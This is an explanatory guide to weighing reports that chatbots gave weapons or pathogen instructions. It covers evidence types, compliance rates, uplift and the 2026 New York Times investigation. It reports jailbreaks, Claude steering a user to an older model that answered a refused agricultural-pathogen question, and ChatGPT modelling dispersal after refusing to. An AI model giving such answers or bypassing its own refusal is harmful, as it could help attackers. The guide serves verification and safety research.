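# How to assess public reports that a chatbot gave dangerous instructions

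## What a report of dangerous chatbot output claims

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. Well-known chatbots include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their makers try to prevent them from helping anyone build a weapon, make a poison or grow a pathogen. The companies filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, ban accounts, and train the chatbots to refuse. Journalists, researchers and police still sometimes report that a chatbot gave such help.

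These reports are hard to check because the text that would prove them is too dangerous to publish. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for an AI company, but withholds the name of the pathogen he discussed with it, at his request. Specialists call this kind of danger an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Researchers who publish a study of AI assistance with weapons may also inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many of the companies' own test reports lack enough information on how the company ran its tests and what the results were, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard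 for reporting chemical and biological tests.

The reader usually gets somebody's description of the evidence, which is easier to weigh if they know what it is supposed to establish. The statement "a chatbot gave dangerous instructions" combines at least seven claims, and some can be true while others are false.

### The seven questions

Two kinds of record can help establish whether the exchange took place. A transcript is the text of all or part of a conversation, as someone presents it. A person can invent a transcript, trim it or leave out earlier turns. A log is the record that the company running the chatbot keeps on its own servers. A log is hard for outsiders to tamper with, but it is also hard for them to see, and the company has an interest in the outcome.

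*Which system, version and settings produced it?* A name such as "ChatGPT" does not identify all three. The model is the trained program that takes in text and computes what text should follow. The product (engineers say "system") is what a company builds around one or more models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A product may also add hidden instructions, filters, a memory of earlier conversations, and routing, which sends a question to one model or another. Researchers often bypass much of this by using the programming interface, or API, through which their own software sends text to a model and receives the answer.

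The same model can behave quite differently in a chat app and through the API. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran long simulated conversations with OpenAI's models and scored the replies for behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat app, and the app referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was much smaller and in the opposite direction. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave chatbots both sides of the same personal quarrel. DeepSeek's model told both parties they were in the right in 43% of cases through its app and 82.3% through its API.

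Neither study measured weapons instructions, so we can infer little about dangerous answers from the size of these gaps. But the gaps do show that a test through the API is weak evidence about the app, and vice versa. Outsiders cannot easily make the API behave like the app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added publicly circulating copies of the hidden instructions to their API requests, and the average difference in accuracy between app and API only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. They also note that companies generally do not reveal which exact version of a model produced an answer in the app. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location. Most reporting forms have a field only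 for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it with their own instructions and settings, and remove its safeguards. A report that "the model answered" may therefore describe a copy that behaves very differently from the version its maker released.

What a report shows depends partly on what the user did to get the output. This can range from asking a plain question, which takes no special skill, to using a jailbreak, a prompt or way of asking that gets a model to answer what its makers trained it to refuse. Many published cases come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. A skilled tester who succeeds after a week has found something different from a teenager who succeeds at once. The user's own knowledge matters too. An expert's questions may already contain half of the answer, so the transcript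 shows what the expert and the chatbot produced together, and a novice might not have got the same result.

*How often does it happen?* A model computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next, picks one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how far the picks stray from the most likely word. The model can therefore refuse a question on one attempt and answer the same question fully on the next, even though nobody has changed anything in between.

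Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, twenty times each at varying temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different outcomes (refusal, partial answer or compliance) on different attempts. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. These percentages should not be applied to ChatGPT or Claude, because the models were small and tested outside any company's product, and because requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable kind. However, ChatGPT and Claude choose their words by random sampling in the same way.

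One success provides little information about the compliance rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives an answer it should have refused to give. If that rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 2%, someone who tries fifty times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A report that mentions only the successful attempt would look the same whether the rate was 2% or 90%.

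*Is the answer correct and complete?* Models make false statements, known as hallucinations, in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones. An answer can also be accurate but omit a step that the rest depends on. If a model complied with a request its makers meant it to refuse, the safeguards failed even if the instructions are nonsense. Whether the instructions would work is a separate question, and it takes a specialist to answer it.

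*Does it add to what books and searches give?* The term for this is uplift, how much better someone does at a harmful task with the chatbot than with other sources alone. Written as a difference of probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the chatbot and other sources) − P(success with other sources alone)

Suppose a novice would succeed 5% of the time with a library and a search engine, and 7% of the time if they also had a chatbot. The uplift is two percentage points, however alarming the transcript looks. Companies often respond to a report by saying that the information was already public. This is relevant but not decisive, because a chatbot may also gather scattered material, explain it and help when something goes wrong. The evidence on uplift is mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe earlier trials that found little or no effect, though many were small and soon out of date. They also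 describe a more recent trial in which models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks.

*Does it still happen?* A report may be out of date because companies replace models, rewrite hidden instructions and tighten filters, and they may keep the same product name when they do. Answers can also change under the same model name. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) records that in November 2025 xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim about equally through the API and on the web, with scores of 74.8 and 71.7. In another round of the same test, the API score stayed at 75 but the web score was close to zero. Public trackers exist for milder subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a website that charts how often AI moderation flags Wikipedia articles, and the model behind part of its record changes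 from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025. A company may also fix the current version of a model while still offering an older, unfixed one. The maker of an open-weight model cannot change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

### Flaw, hazard and incident

Besides the seven questions about an answer and its usefulness, a reader needs to know what kind of event is behind the report. The terms for this are fairly settled, at least in theory. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on the safety or security of an AI system, or on its other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have hurt anyone. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, which is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a violation of policy.

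A red-teamer who gets a forbidden answer has shown that the chatbot has a flaw. If the same flaw exists in a free app that millions of people use, it is also a hazard. A real user's conversation shows that someone outside a test wanted the answer, though that person may have been a novelist, a worried parent or merely curious. A report of harm goes further, but a person who consulted a chatbot and later hurt someone may have learned nothing from it that mattered. One case falls between real use and harm. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat accuse a doctor of planning an attack, and a lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that he sought information already accessible online. That is relevant to whether ChatGPT made him more capable of an attack, but it doesn't establish what ChatGPT answered.

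Under the definition above, a breach of policy is enough to make an "incident", so an incident may involve no victim. The term is even broader in databases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also accepts hazards and vulnerabilities. For example, it gives an incident number to NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), an account of tests by journalists. The number of entries in such a database therefore doesn't show how many attacks were carried out or attempted.

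### One headline, two stories

A headline about a fictional chatbot might read, "Marlow explained how to make a banned poison, scientist says." Either of these two sets of facts might lie behind it.

| Question | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Did the exchange take place? | Yes, the company's log matches the transcript | Yes, the company's log matches the transcript |
| Which system, version and settings? | The free app, current version, default settings | Last year's model, through the API |
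| What did the user do? | Asked plainly | Used a jailbreak after days of trying |
| How often does it happen? | 18 of 20 fresh attempts | 1 of 200 fresh attempts |
| Is the answer correct and complete? | Two chemists, working separately, found no gaps | One step is wrong and two are missing |
| Does it add to other sources? | In a trial on a harmless stand-in task, novices with Marlow did much better than novices without it | Nobody has run a trial; an old textbook covers the same ground |
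| Does it still happen? | Yes, on the day of publication | No, the company has withdrawn the model |

In both stories, the headline is true, the scientist is honest, and the company could confirm the exchange without misleading anyone. But the first story would justify taking the app offline that afternoon, while the second describes a flaw in a model the company no longer offers.

The other questions also need separate answers. If the two chemists vouch for the instructions, Marlow still may not have written them, since a forger could have copied them from the textbook. If the textbook does contain every step, the safeguards still failed, and they may fail next on a subject that no textbook covers. A rate of 18 in 20 through the API doesn't establish the rate in the app. If Marlow refuses when a reporter asks it the same question the morning after publication, the company may have fixed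 the problem overnight, the app may have routed the question to a different model, or the refusal may be one of the 2 in 20 expected even if nothing changed.

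## Screenshots, shared links, exports and server logs as proof

The usual evidence that an exchange with a chatbot took place is a screenshot, a screen recording, a shared link, an account export or the company's server log. These records differ mainly in who could have changed them before the reader saw them, and none is conclusive alone. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *VCT*, a proposal for chat records that expose tampering, that chatbot platforms have no reliable way to verify what a model generated, in what context and when.

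### From screenshot to server log

Anyone can forge a screenshot without image-editing software, because web browsers let users change the text of a page on their own screen, and a picture of the altered page looks just like a real one. A genuine screenshot can also mislead. It usually shows only one or two exchanges and omits earlier turns, where the user may have set up a fictional scenario or pasted in a textbook page for the chatbot to tidy up. It also leaves out the company's hidden instructions, anything the product remembered from earlier chats, and the number of times the user asked for a new answer.

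A screen recording is harder to fake than a screenshot. A careful tester starts recording before logging in, shows the address bar, opens a new chat, types the question and reloads the page at the end. Reloading fetches the conversation from the company's server again, which removes any edits made in the browser. A determined person could still film a copy of the site running on their own computer. A more common problem is that the tester decides when to film and can publish one session out of twenty. The recording also won't show memory or custom instructions unless the tester opens the settings page.

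Several chatbots let a user create a shared link, a web address where other people can read a conversation. If the address really belongs to the company, then the company hosts the page and the user can't retouch it like a picture. But as Xing and colleagues point out, the content behind such a link can often change on the server, and the page may omit or reorder parts of what the user meant to share. Chat apps also let people delete messages, edit an earlier question or regenerate an answer, and an edit or a new answer starts another branch of the conversation. If the shared page shows only the last branch, a chatbot that refused four times before complying may appear to have complied at once. A shared link also exposes any dangerous instructions to anyone who has the address. The company has good reason to take such a page down, so a dead link is weak evidence of a hoax.

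An account export is a file of a user's stored conversations that the company sends on request. It can cover months of chats, so a reviewer can look for rehearsals and failed attempts that a single shared link would not reveal. It may also include times and model names, depending on the company. But once downloaded, the file is ordinary text that anyone can edit without leaving a trace. A reporter can reduce this risk by watching the user request and download a fresh copy. Even a fresh copy will lack chats the user had already deleted, and it may not show hidden instructions or filters.

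The server log is the strongest of these records, since users can't alter it. It can include details the user never sees, such as which model answered and whether a filter was triggered. Its main weakness is that the company alone controls how the log is stored and presented. Xing and colleagues describe court cases that already rely on chat records, including the criminal case *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT. In these cases, the authenticity of the records rested on seized devices, later admissions, or the assumption that nobody had tampered with the platform's logs. A log also identifies the account, but not necessarily the person using it.

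When a user's copy and the company's log agree, the exchange very probably took place, because the user and the company usually have opposite interests. They can still disagree about which parts of the exchange matter.

### Selective quotation in the Raine case

The best documented dispute of this kind concerns suicide rather than weapons. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and both sides have since based their arguments on the same chats.

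According to the family's figures in Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. OpenAI answered in court that a "full reading" of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context.

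These figures are compatible. A reply that recommends a crisis line often contains the word "suicide", so some of the 100 referrals are probably among the 1,275 mentions. A reply that recommended a crisis line but continued the harmful discussion would add one to each side's count. To judge how well the safeguards worked, we would need to know how many messages called for a referral, how many of those got one, and what else the replies contained. The complaint does address how often ChatGPT made referrals when they were needed, alleging that it sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not.

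The press could show only small pieces of this record. The family gave reporters portions of the transcripts, and PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* quotes 39 words of a 384-word reply in which ChatGPT presented itself as a better confidant than Raine's brother. The quoted words are disturbing, and it is hard to imagine a context that would make them harmless, but a reader can't tell whether the other 345 words softened the message or made it worse.

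OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders could not check its accusation of selective quotation either. The company later said the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. That counts somewhat in the family's favour, because a party hiding context would not normally want most of the record public. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, did not concede that context excused the company. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, quotes him as calling its response "disturbing" and objecting that OpenAI blamed Raine for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act. In these accounts, neither side accuses the other of inventing text.

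Somebody has to cut weapons instructions from a transcript before it is published, and the cuts can make the chatbot's answer look worse or milder than it was. It looks worse if the editor removes a refusal, a warning, a fictional setting or technical text that the user pasted in. It looks milder if a company quotes only the opening warning, or if a newspaper replaces precise steps with a vague outline. Because an ellipsis doesn't show what was removed, a publisher can help by stating roughly how many words it cut, what kind of material they contained, and whether the user or the chatbot wrote them.

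### Failed attempts

A complete transcript of one conversation can still be a selective record if the tester had many other conversations that produced no dangerous instructions. Two copyright cases show how hard it is to make people disclose such unsuccessful attempts.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors supported their complaint with examples of ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI called "cherry-picked", according to Bloomberg Law. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over their account settings, prompts and outputs, including those from unsuccessful tests. The authors argued that OpenAI could run its own tests, but the judge thought this was impossible without the exact settings and prompts (Washington Legal Foundation, 2025). In August 2024 a district judge overruled the part about unsuccessful tests because the choice of questions reveals the lawyers' thinking, which the law protects.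 The authors still had to disclose how they obtained the examples in their complaint.

In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, music publishers produced about 4,659 records of prompts and Claude's answers that they had relied on, and withheld the rest. Anthropic objected that the successes would prove little if they took "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts". This is statistically sound, because the compliance rate can't be calculated from successes alone. But the court refused Anthropic's request for the withheld records, mainly because it was too broad for that stage of the case.

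The court also ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million randomly selected prompt-output pairs from its own logs, so that the publishers could see how often users' conversations related to song lyrics. The size of the sample follows from how rare the experts expected such conversations to be. For a share *p* and a relative margin of error *e*, at 95% confidence, the required sample is about

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *e*²)

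With *p* = 0.00006 and *e* = 11.3%, this gives roughly 5 million records, of which about 300 would be relevant. The 5% margin the publishers wanted would have required nearly 26 million records, and Anthropic's 25% about 1 million. Requests for weapons instructions may well be rarer than requests for lyrics, and if so, measuring them would require an even larger sample.

In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, the company agreed to produce 20 million de-identified logs out of the tens of billions it had preserved. It then proposed to search them for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains that in January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to produce the whole sample. The court's reasons concerned copyright law, but keyword searches have the same limits in any study of chat logs.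 They miss conversations that use other words, and nobody can calculate a rate without the rest of the sample.

### How long the logs last

A log can settle a dispute only if it still exists. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out the company's retention periods, along with the accounts that fell under a court order to preserve data that year:

| Type of account | What OpenAI keeps | Under the 2025 order? |
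|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus, Pro | A deleted chat leaves the account at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Yes |
| Team | Users control retention; deleted or unsaved chats go within 30 days | Yes |
| Enterprise, Edu | The customer's administrators control retention; deleted chats go within 30 days | No |
| API | Inputs and outputs leave OpenAI's logs after 30 days, though customers may store some for their own applications | Yes |
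| API with zero data retention | Nothing; OpenAI never logs the inputs and outputs | No |

OpenAI may keep material longer for legal reasons and, for consumer chats, security reasons. A free user's chat can stay in the account for years if the user never deletes it, but an API test automatically disappears from the logs after a month. Researchers who test through the API therefore have less time to ask for confirmation than app users. Other developers set their own periods and can revise them, so it helps to check the policy in force on the day of the test.

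In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang interrupted this schedule by ordering OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats, which do not stay in a user's history. She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It is reasonable to suspect that deleted chats also contain a disproportionate share of weapons instructions, because someone who has obtained them has an obvious motive to delete the chat. A sample of only surviving chats may therefore understate how often a chatbot gives such instructions.

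The broad duty ended on 26 September 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* quotes the later order, which freed OpenAI from having to "preserve and segregate" such logs in future. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving output from certain accounts that the parties had agreed on.

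A chat that a free user in Texas deleted in June 2025 may still have existed a year later, while one that the same user deleted in January 2026 was probably gone by March. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can access the saved data, and only to meet legal obligations, so a journalist probably can't use it to confirm a transcript. The episode shows that a court can suspend a company's normal deletion schedule, though this preserves only conversations that the company logged.

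### Technical ways to authenticate an answer

Cryptography and statistics offer some checks that do not depend on a company's word, or depend on it less.

A recording of the encrypted connection between a browser and a chatbot's server does not prove what the server sent. The connection uses a standard called TLS, in which the server presents a certificate that establishes its identity and the two sides then agree on secret keys. These keys keep eavesdroppers out, but because both sides hold the same ones, the user could encrypt a forged reply and claim that the server sent it.

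A system called TLSNotary solves this by bringing in another computer, the notary. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) and Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, describe how it works:

1. The user's computer and the notary set up the connection jointly, so that neither can complete the session alone. To the server this looks like any other connection.
2. The user sends a question and receives the answer. The notary takes part in the encryption but can't read the text.
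3. The notary signs a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the content of the session without revealing it.
4. The user gives a journalist the signed commitment and whichever parts of the session they want to disclose.
5. The journalist checks those parts against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

A successful check shows that a particular server sent those words, but that server may not belong to the company that made the model. Grigor and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o through another provider, RedPill, so a proof from that session would show what RedPill's server sent. A tester can also run fifty notarised sessions and show only one, or present an old proof as new. The journalist also has to trust the notary, because a notary that colludes with the user can sign a forgery.

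The method works without the chatbot company's help, and the delay is tolerable. In Grigor and colleagues' tests, a direct call to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds, and a notarised one took about 2.5. By the 32nd message, the notarised call took 6.6 seconds because each request sends the whole conversation again. The public notary they used accepted only 4 kilobytes of upload per session, which is less than a thousand words of English. For a long conversation, the tester would have to set up their own notary, which would undermine the proof unless someone independent operated it.

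*Binding Agent ID* (2025) outlines how a user could prove that a connection was valid and that certain text appeared in the server's response, without disclosing the rest of the conversation. The user's computer records the encrypted session and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. This would suit dangerous transcripts, but because the user holds the keys, the method still requires an outside witness to the connection.

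*Signed outputs.* A company could also sign each answer with a private key that only it holds, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Xing and colleagues have designed a version that handles edited and regenerated messages. Their software gives every question and answer a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single letter is altered. Each hash also covers the previous one, so altering a message changes every later hash. A regenerated answer starts a new branch, and the old branch stays on record. A deleted conversation leaves a marker. The user and the company then both sign one hash that covers the whole account.

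In a prototype for signing chat records, the main cryptographic operations took a few milliseconds at most, and the extra data came to only 0.9% of storage for a record with 21 kilobytes of text. A signature proves that the company vouched for this text as part of this account, and neither side can easily deny it later. But someone who receives only a signed excerpt doesn't see the conversation's other branches, so the tester could leave out the refusals. The scheme also requires the company to take part, and companies have little commercial reason to make embarrassing answers easier to prove.

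Someone who has the model's files can run a transcript back through it and see the probability it gives each word, given the text before it. If many words in a passage have near-zero probability, the passage probably came from somewhere else. High probabilities are weaker evidence that a transcript is real, because a forger with access to the same model can have it write the fake.

The check becomes much stricter if the company also reveals the random numbers it used. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "yes" if the number is below 0.7. If the draw was 0.82, the word has to be "no". Different chips and software round their calculations differently, so the boundary might fall at 0.6999, and an occasional word will differ for that reason alone. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method that tolerates such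 differences and still detects subtle changes in how a provider runs a model. The method had not been evaluated with speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up models. The paper also recommends that providers adopt standard reference software so that outsiders can check their work.

Re-running a transcript takes modest computing power, but outsiders can do it only with open-weight models; for ChatGPT or Claude, the company would have to do it. Cryptographic proofs of the computation could in principle remove this limit. In *Sable* (2026), the person checking the proof recomputes the random values and confirms that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, match a commitment. In 2025, Grigor and colleagues estimated that such proofs added 100 to 10,000 times the computation of running the model normally, and considered the approach practical only for very small models.

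To check whether a service runs a particular model, a tester can put the same harmless question many times to both the service and a known copy of the model, then compare the spread of answers. Suppose the known copy, asked to name a colour, answers "blue" 60% of the time and the service does so 40% of the time. With 200 answers from each, the 20-point gap is about four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten answers from each, the gap is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

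Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the model to compare against can run this test with a few hundred short queries. It can reveal that a service is supplying a different model from the one it claims to offer, although hidden instructions or different settings can also make the outputs differ. The result applies only to the service at the time of the test, so it is weak evidence about an older transcript.

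### The minimum record

Most testers will never notarise a connection. They can still keep a record that lets somebody else check their claim, and should write it down during the test, since much of it is hard to reconstruct later. It should contain:

- the full conversation from the first turn, including files, pasted text and any answers the tester regenerated or deleted;
- the date and time, with the time zone, so that the company can find the log;
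- the type of account, which affects both the safeguards and how long the log lasts;
- the model and version, exactly as the product or API gave them;
- the access route, meaning the app, the website, the API or another company's product;
- the settings, including temperature, memory, web search and any custom instructions;
- the tester's location, because local law can change what a product does;
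- all failed attempts, in order, with the same details.

Longpre and colleagues found that developers' forms often ask for less than this, but a tester can attach the rest. The tester should keep the unedited original in secure storage and make cuts only in a copy. Records of failed attempts are the easiest to lose, because testers rarely take screenshots of refusals. A tally made during the test ("refused, refused, partial answer, refused, full answer") is enough to prevent one success in five attempts from looking like success on the only attempt.

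## Transcripts that experts gave to reporters

Some of the best-known reports of dangerous chatbot answers come from specialists who test chatbots and share the results with a newspaper. Reporters can read the full transcript, show it to other specialists and ask the company for comment. Readers see only a summary and a few quoted phrases, so they have to trust that the expert chose fair examples.

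The most detailed example is an investigation The New York Times published in April 2026. The newspaper obtained more than a dozen chatbot conversations from experts whom AI companies had enlisted to look for catastrophic risks in their products. Its reporters also put some questions to chatbots, showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity, and asked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to respond. The article mentions several pathogens without naming them and leaves out the technical steps. Outsiders could check some of its cases much more fully than others.

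### From the reporters' own tests to an unnamed chatbot

The reporters ran two of the tests themselves, so those results don't depend on an expert's account. In one, they used a standard jailbreak and ChatGPT discussed details of a lethal virus. That is first-hand evidence against a named product, but "discussed details" could mean anything from a textbook summary to a laboratory protocol, and the reporters don't say how many attempts it took.

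The other test followed up a tip from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to make it refuse to discuss a particular microbe that threatens agriculture. When the reporters asked about the microbe, Claude refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which then described the conditions under which the microbe could destroy thousands of acres of an important crop. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company offers the switch on purpose because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That is plausible as a general policy, but in this test the older model answered the question that the newer one had refused.

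Esvelt's own transcripts are the next strongest evidence. He named the products, so each company could respond to a specific exchange. Google's Gemini listed five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry and estimated the economic damage from each. In another chat, it told him how to get a biological weapon past airport security. Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin that would sterilise rodents. ChatGPT explained how a weather balloon could spread biological material over an American city. He considered other chats too dangerous to share.

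Esvelt sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, and often as a version of himself, a scientist exploring virology. The article doesn't show which role led to which answer. The role matters because a company might reasonably want its chatbot to tell a virologist more than it tells a stranger, and failing to distinguish a real virologist from a fake one is a different problem from answering everybody.

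Unusually, a reader can spot the failure in the balloon conversation without any expertise. ChatGPT first warned repeatedly about the dangers. It then refused to model how biological material such as seeds, pollen and spores would disperse, saying the information would be too easy to misuse. Later it modelled the spread of pollen over a large western city, which plainly contradicts the refusal. But a model's stated reason for refusing is not necessarily its maker's policy, and OpenAI may never have meant to block questions about pollen. So although the exchange is good evidence that the refusal was unreliable, it is fairly weak evidence that the answer was dangerous.

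A scientist in the Midwest asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for a "step-by-step protocol" for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. It returned 8,000 words on acquiring and assembling the genetic pieces. The scientist said the protocol was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. He asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisals, so readers can't look up his field or his record. They also can't tell whether the errors were as minor as a wrong temperature that any student would notice or as serious as a missing step that makes the rest useless.

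The article's opening case is its most frightening and the hardest to check. In the summer of 2025 a company hired the Stanford microbiologist David Relman to test a chatbot before its release. He said the chatbot explained how to alter a well-known pathogen so that it would resist treatment, pointed out a security lapse in a large public transit system, and outlined a plan to maximise casualties and avoid being caught. Relman named neither the pathogen nor the chatbot. The reporters attribute the whole account to him and don't say whether they read the transcript. His reputation is good evidence that something alarming happened, but it doesn't show which chatbot was involved or whether the version the public now uses would do the same.

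### Confidentiality agreements

Relman withheld the pathogen's name because he was afraid of inspiring an attack, and the chatbot's name because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Withholding the chatbot's name mainly protects the company, since the name would be of little use to an attacker who can try every chatbot.

Because Relman's account doesn't name the company, no company had to answer it, whereas Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had to answer Esvelt's. Other researchers can't repeat Relman's test. Customers of every chatbot company have the same vague reason to worry, and the company responsible loses no more trust than its competitors. Relman said the company added some safeguards after his tests but that he found them insufficient. Outsiders can't judge whether the safeguards were sufficient without knowing which product he tested.

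Companies have legitimate reasons for these confidentiality agreements. An unreleased product is a trade secret, and early testers may see it before all the safeguards are in place. Without them, some companies would probably let in fewer outside testers or none. But the agreements also skew what the public hears. An expert who tested a chatbot for weeks and found nothing alarming may also be barred from saying so, and newspapers have less reason to call that expert.

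A report can withhold dangerous details and still name the product. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, published in July 2023, omits the details of the company's biological tests, which it calls highly sensitive, but it says whose model the experts tested, for how long and with what general result. Because a company chooses what to include in such a post, it is no substitute for an account from a tester who is free to talk.

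### What the reviewers and companies disagreed about

The companies replied to four of the exchanges in enough detail to compare their answers with what the scientists said.

| Exchange | What a scientist said | What the company said | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on threats to cattle and on airport security | Esvelt presented the chats as scientific rigour combined with strategic reasoning | An earlier model wrote them; Google's biologists found the information public and not harmful | Usefulness |
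| Claude's recipe for a rodent toxin | Esvelt: a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily | Plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act | Usefulness, and perhaps accuracy |
| ChatGPT on weather balloons | Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert: such logistical details could help skilled biologists refine an attack | It did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm" | Usefulness, and to whom |
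| Deep Research's virus protocol | The anonymous scientist: partly wrong, but potentially a significant help | Google's newest models would no longer answer the request | Whether it still happens |

In the article, none of the three companies denies that the exchanges took place, and Google practically concedes it by saying that an earlier model produced the Gemini chats. All three argue instead that the chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the chats with named products are authentic, even though nobody has published them in full.

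Accuracy received much less attention. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic", but that is an opinion about planning and is little help in judging the laboratory steps. Other experts responded by citing published research on what AI models can do in biology. The article doesn't report each of the seven verdicts, so we don't know how many reviewers thought the transcripts were dangerous, or whether any of them checked a protocol line by line.

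The two sides were partly talking about different people when they discussed how useful the transcripts would be. Kuhn said that experienced actors often struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon. A biologist may know nothing about weather or dispersal, so a chatbot could help by collecting information on those subjects, even if all of it is already public. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, comparing the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. But he was also concerned about experienced people using AI. If Kuhn and Palacios are right, "the information is public" and "a novice couldn't use it" are reasonable replies to a fear about novices, but they don't settle whether a chatbot could help skilled users.

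This makes the experts' own reactions more informative than they might seem. Relman said the chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. If so, it gave a specialist new ideas, at least about planning an attack. But those ideas may have been bad, and only someone who knows about transit security could say whether the lapse was real.

Google's reply about the virus protocol leaves unclear why its newest models refuse the "more serious" requests if the chats were harmless. Google may be acting out of caution, just as Sanderford said Anthropic accepts some unnecessary refusals in biology to be safe. A refusal rule therefore doesn't prove that a company considers an earlier answer dangerous. The article also cites a report that Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological requests, so Google's assurance needs testing.

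### The interests of the people involved

The New York Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies, and that Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The lawsuit gives the newspaper a reason to welcome bad news about ChatGPT, but it doesn't seem to have distorted the choice of examples much, since the article is at least as critical of Google and the pollen model is one of the milder ones.

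Esvelt's consulting could make him gentler towards his clients, or it could give him a stake in the demand for expert testers. His opinions probably influence him more. He has warned about synthetic biology for years, and he thinks companies should censor more kinds of biological information and share it only with approved users. He chose which chats to give reporters, and someone who wants stricter filters has little reason to include chats in which the chatbot refused to answer. None of this suggests that he made anything up.

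Companies have an interest in describing their products' answers as harmless, and the biologists who reviewed the Gemini chats for Google work there. The seven outside reviewers are more independent and can correct an expert's misjudgment of a transcript. But they saw only the transcripts that the experts had shared, so they can't correct for how those were selected.

### The test tubes at the White House

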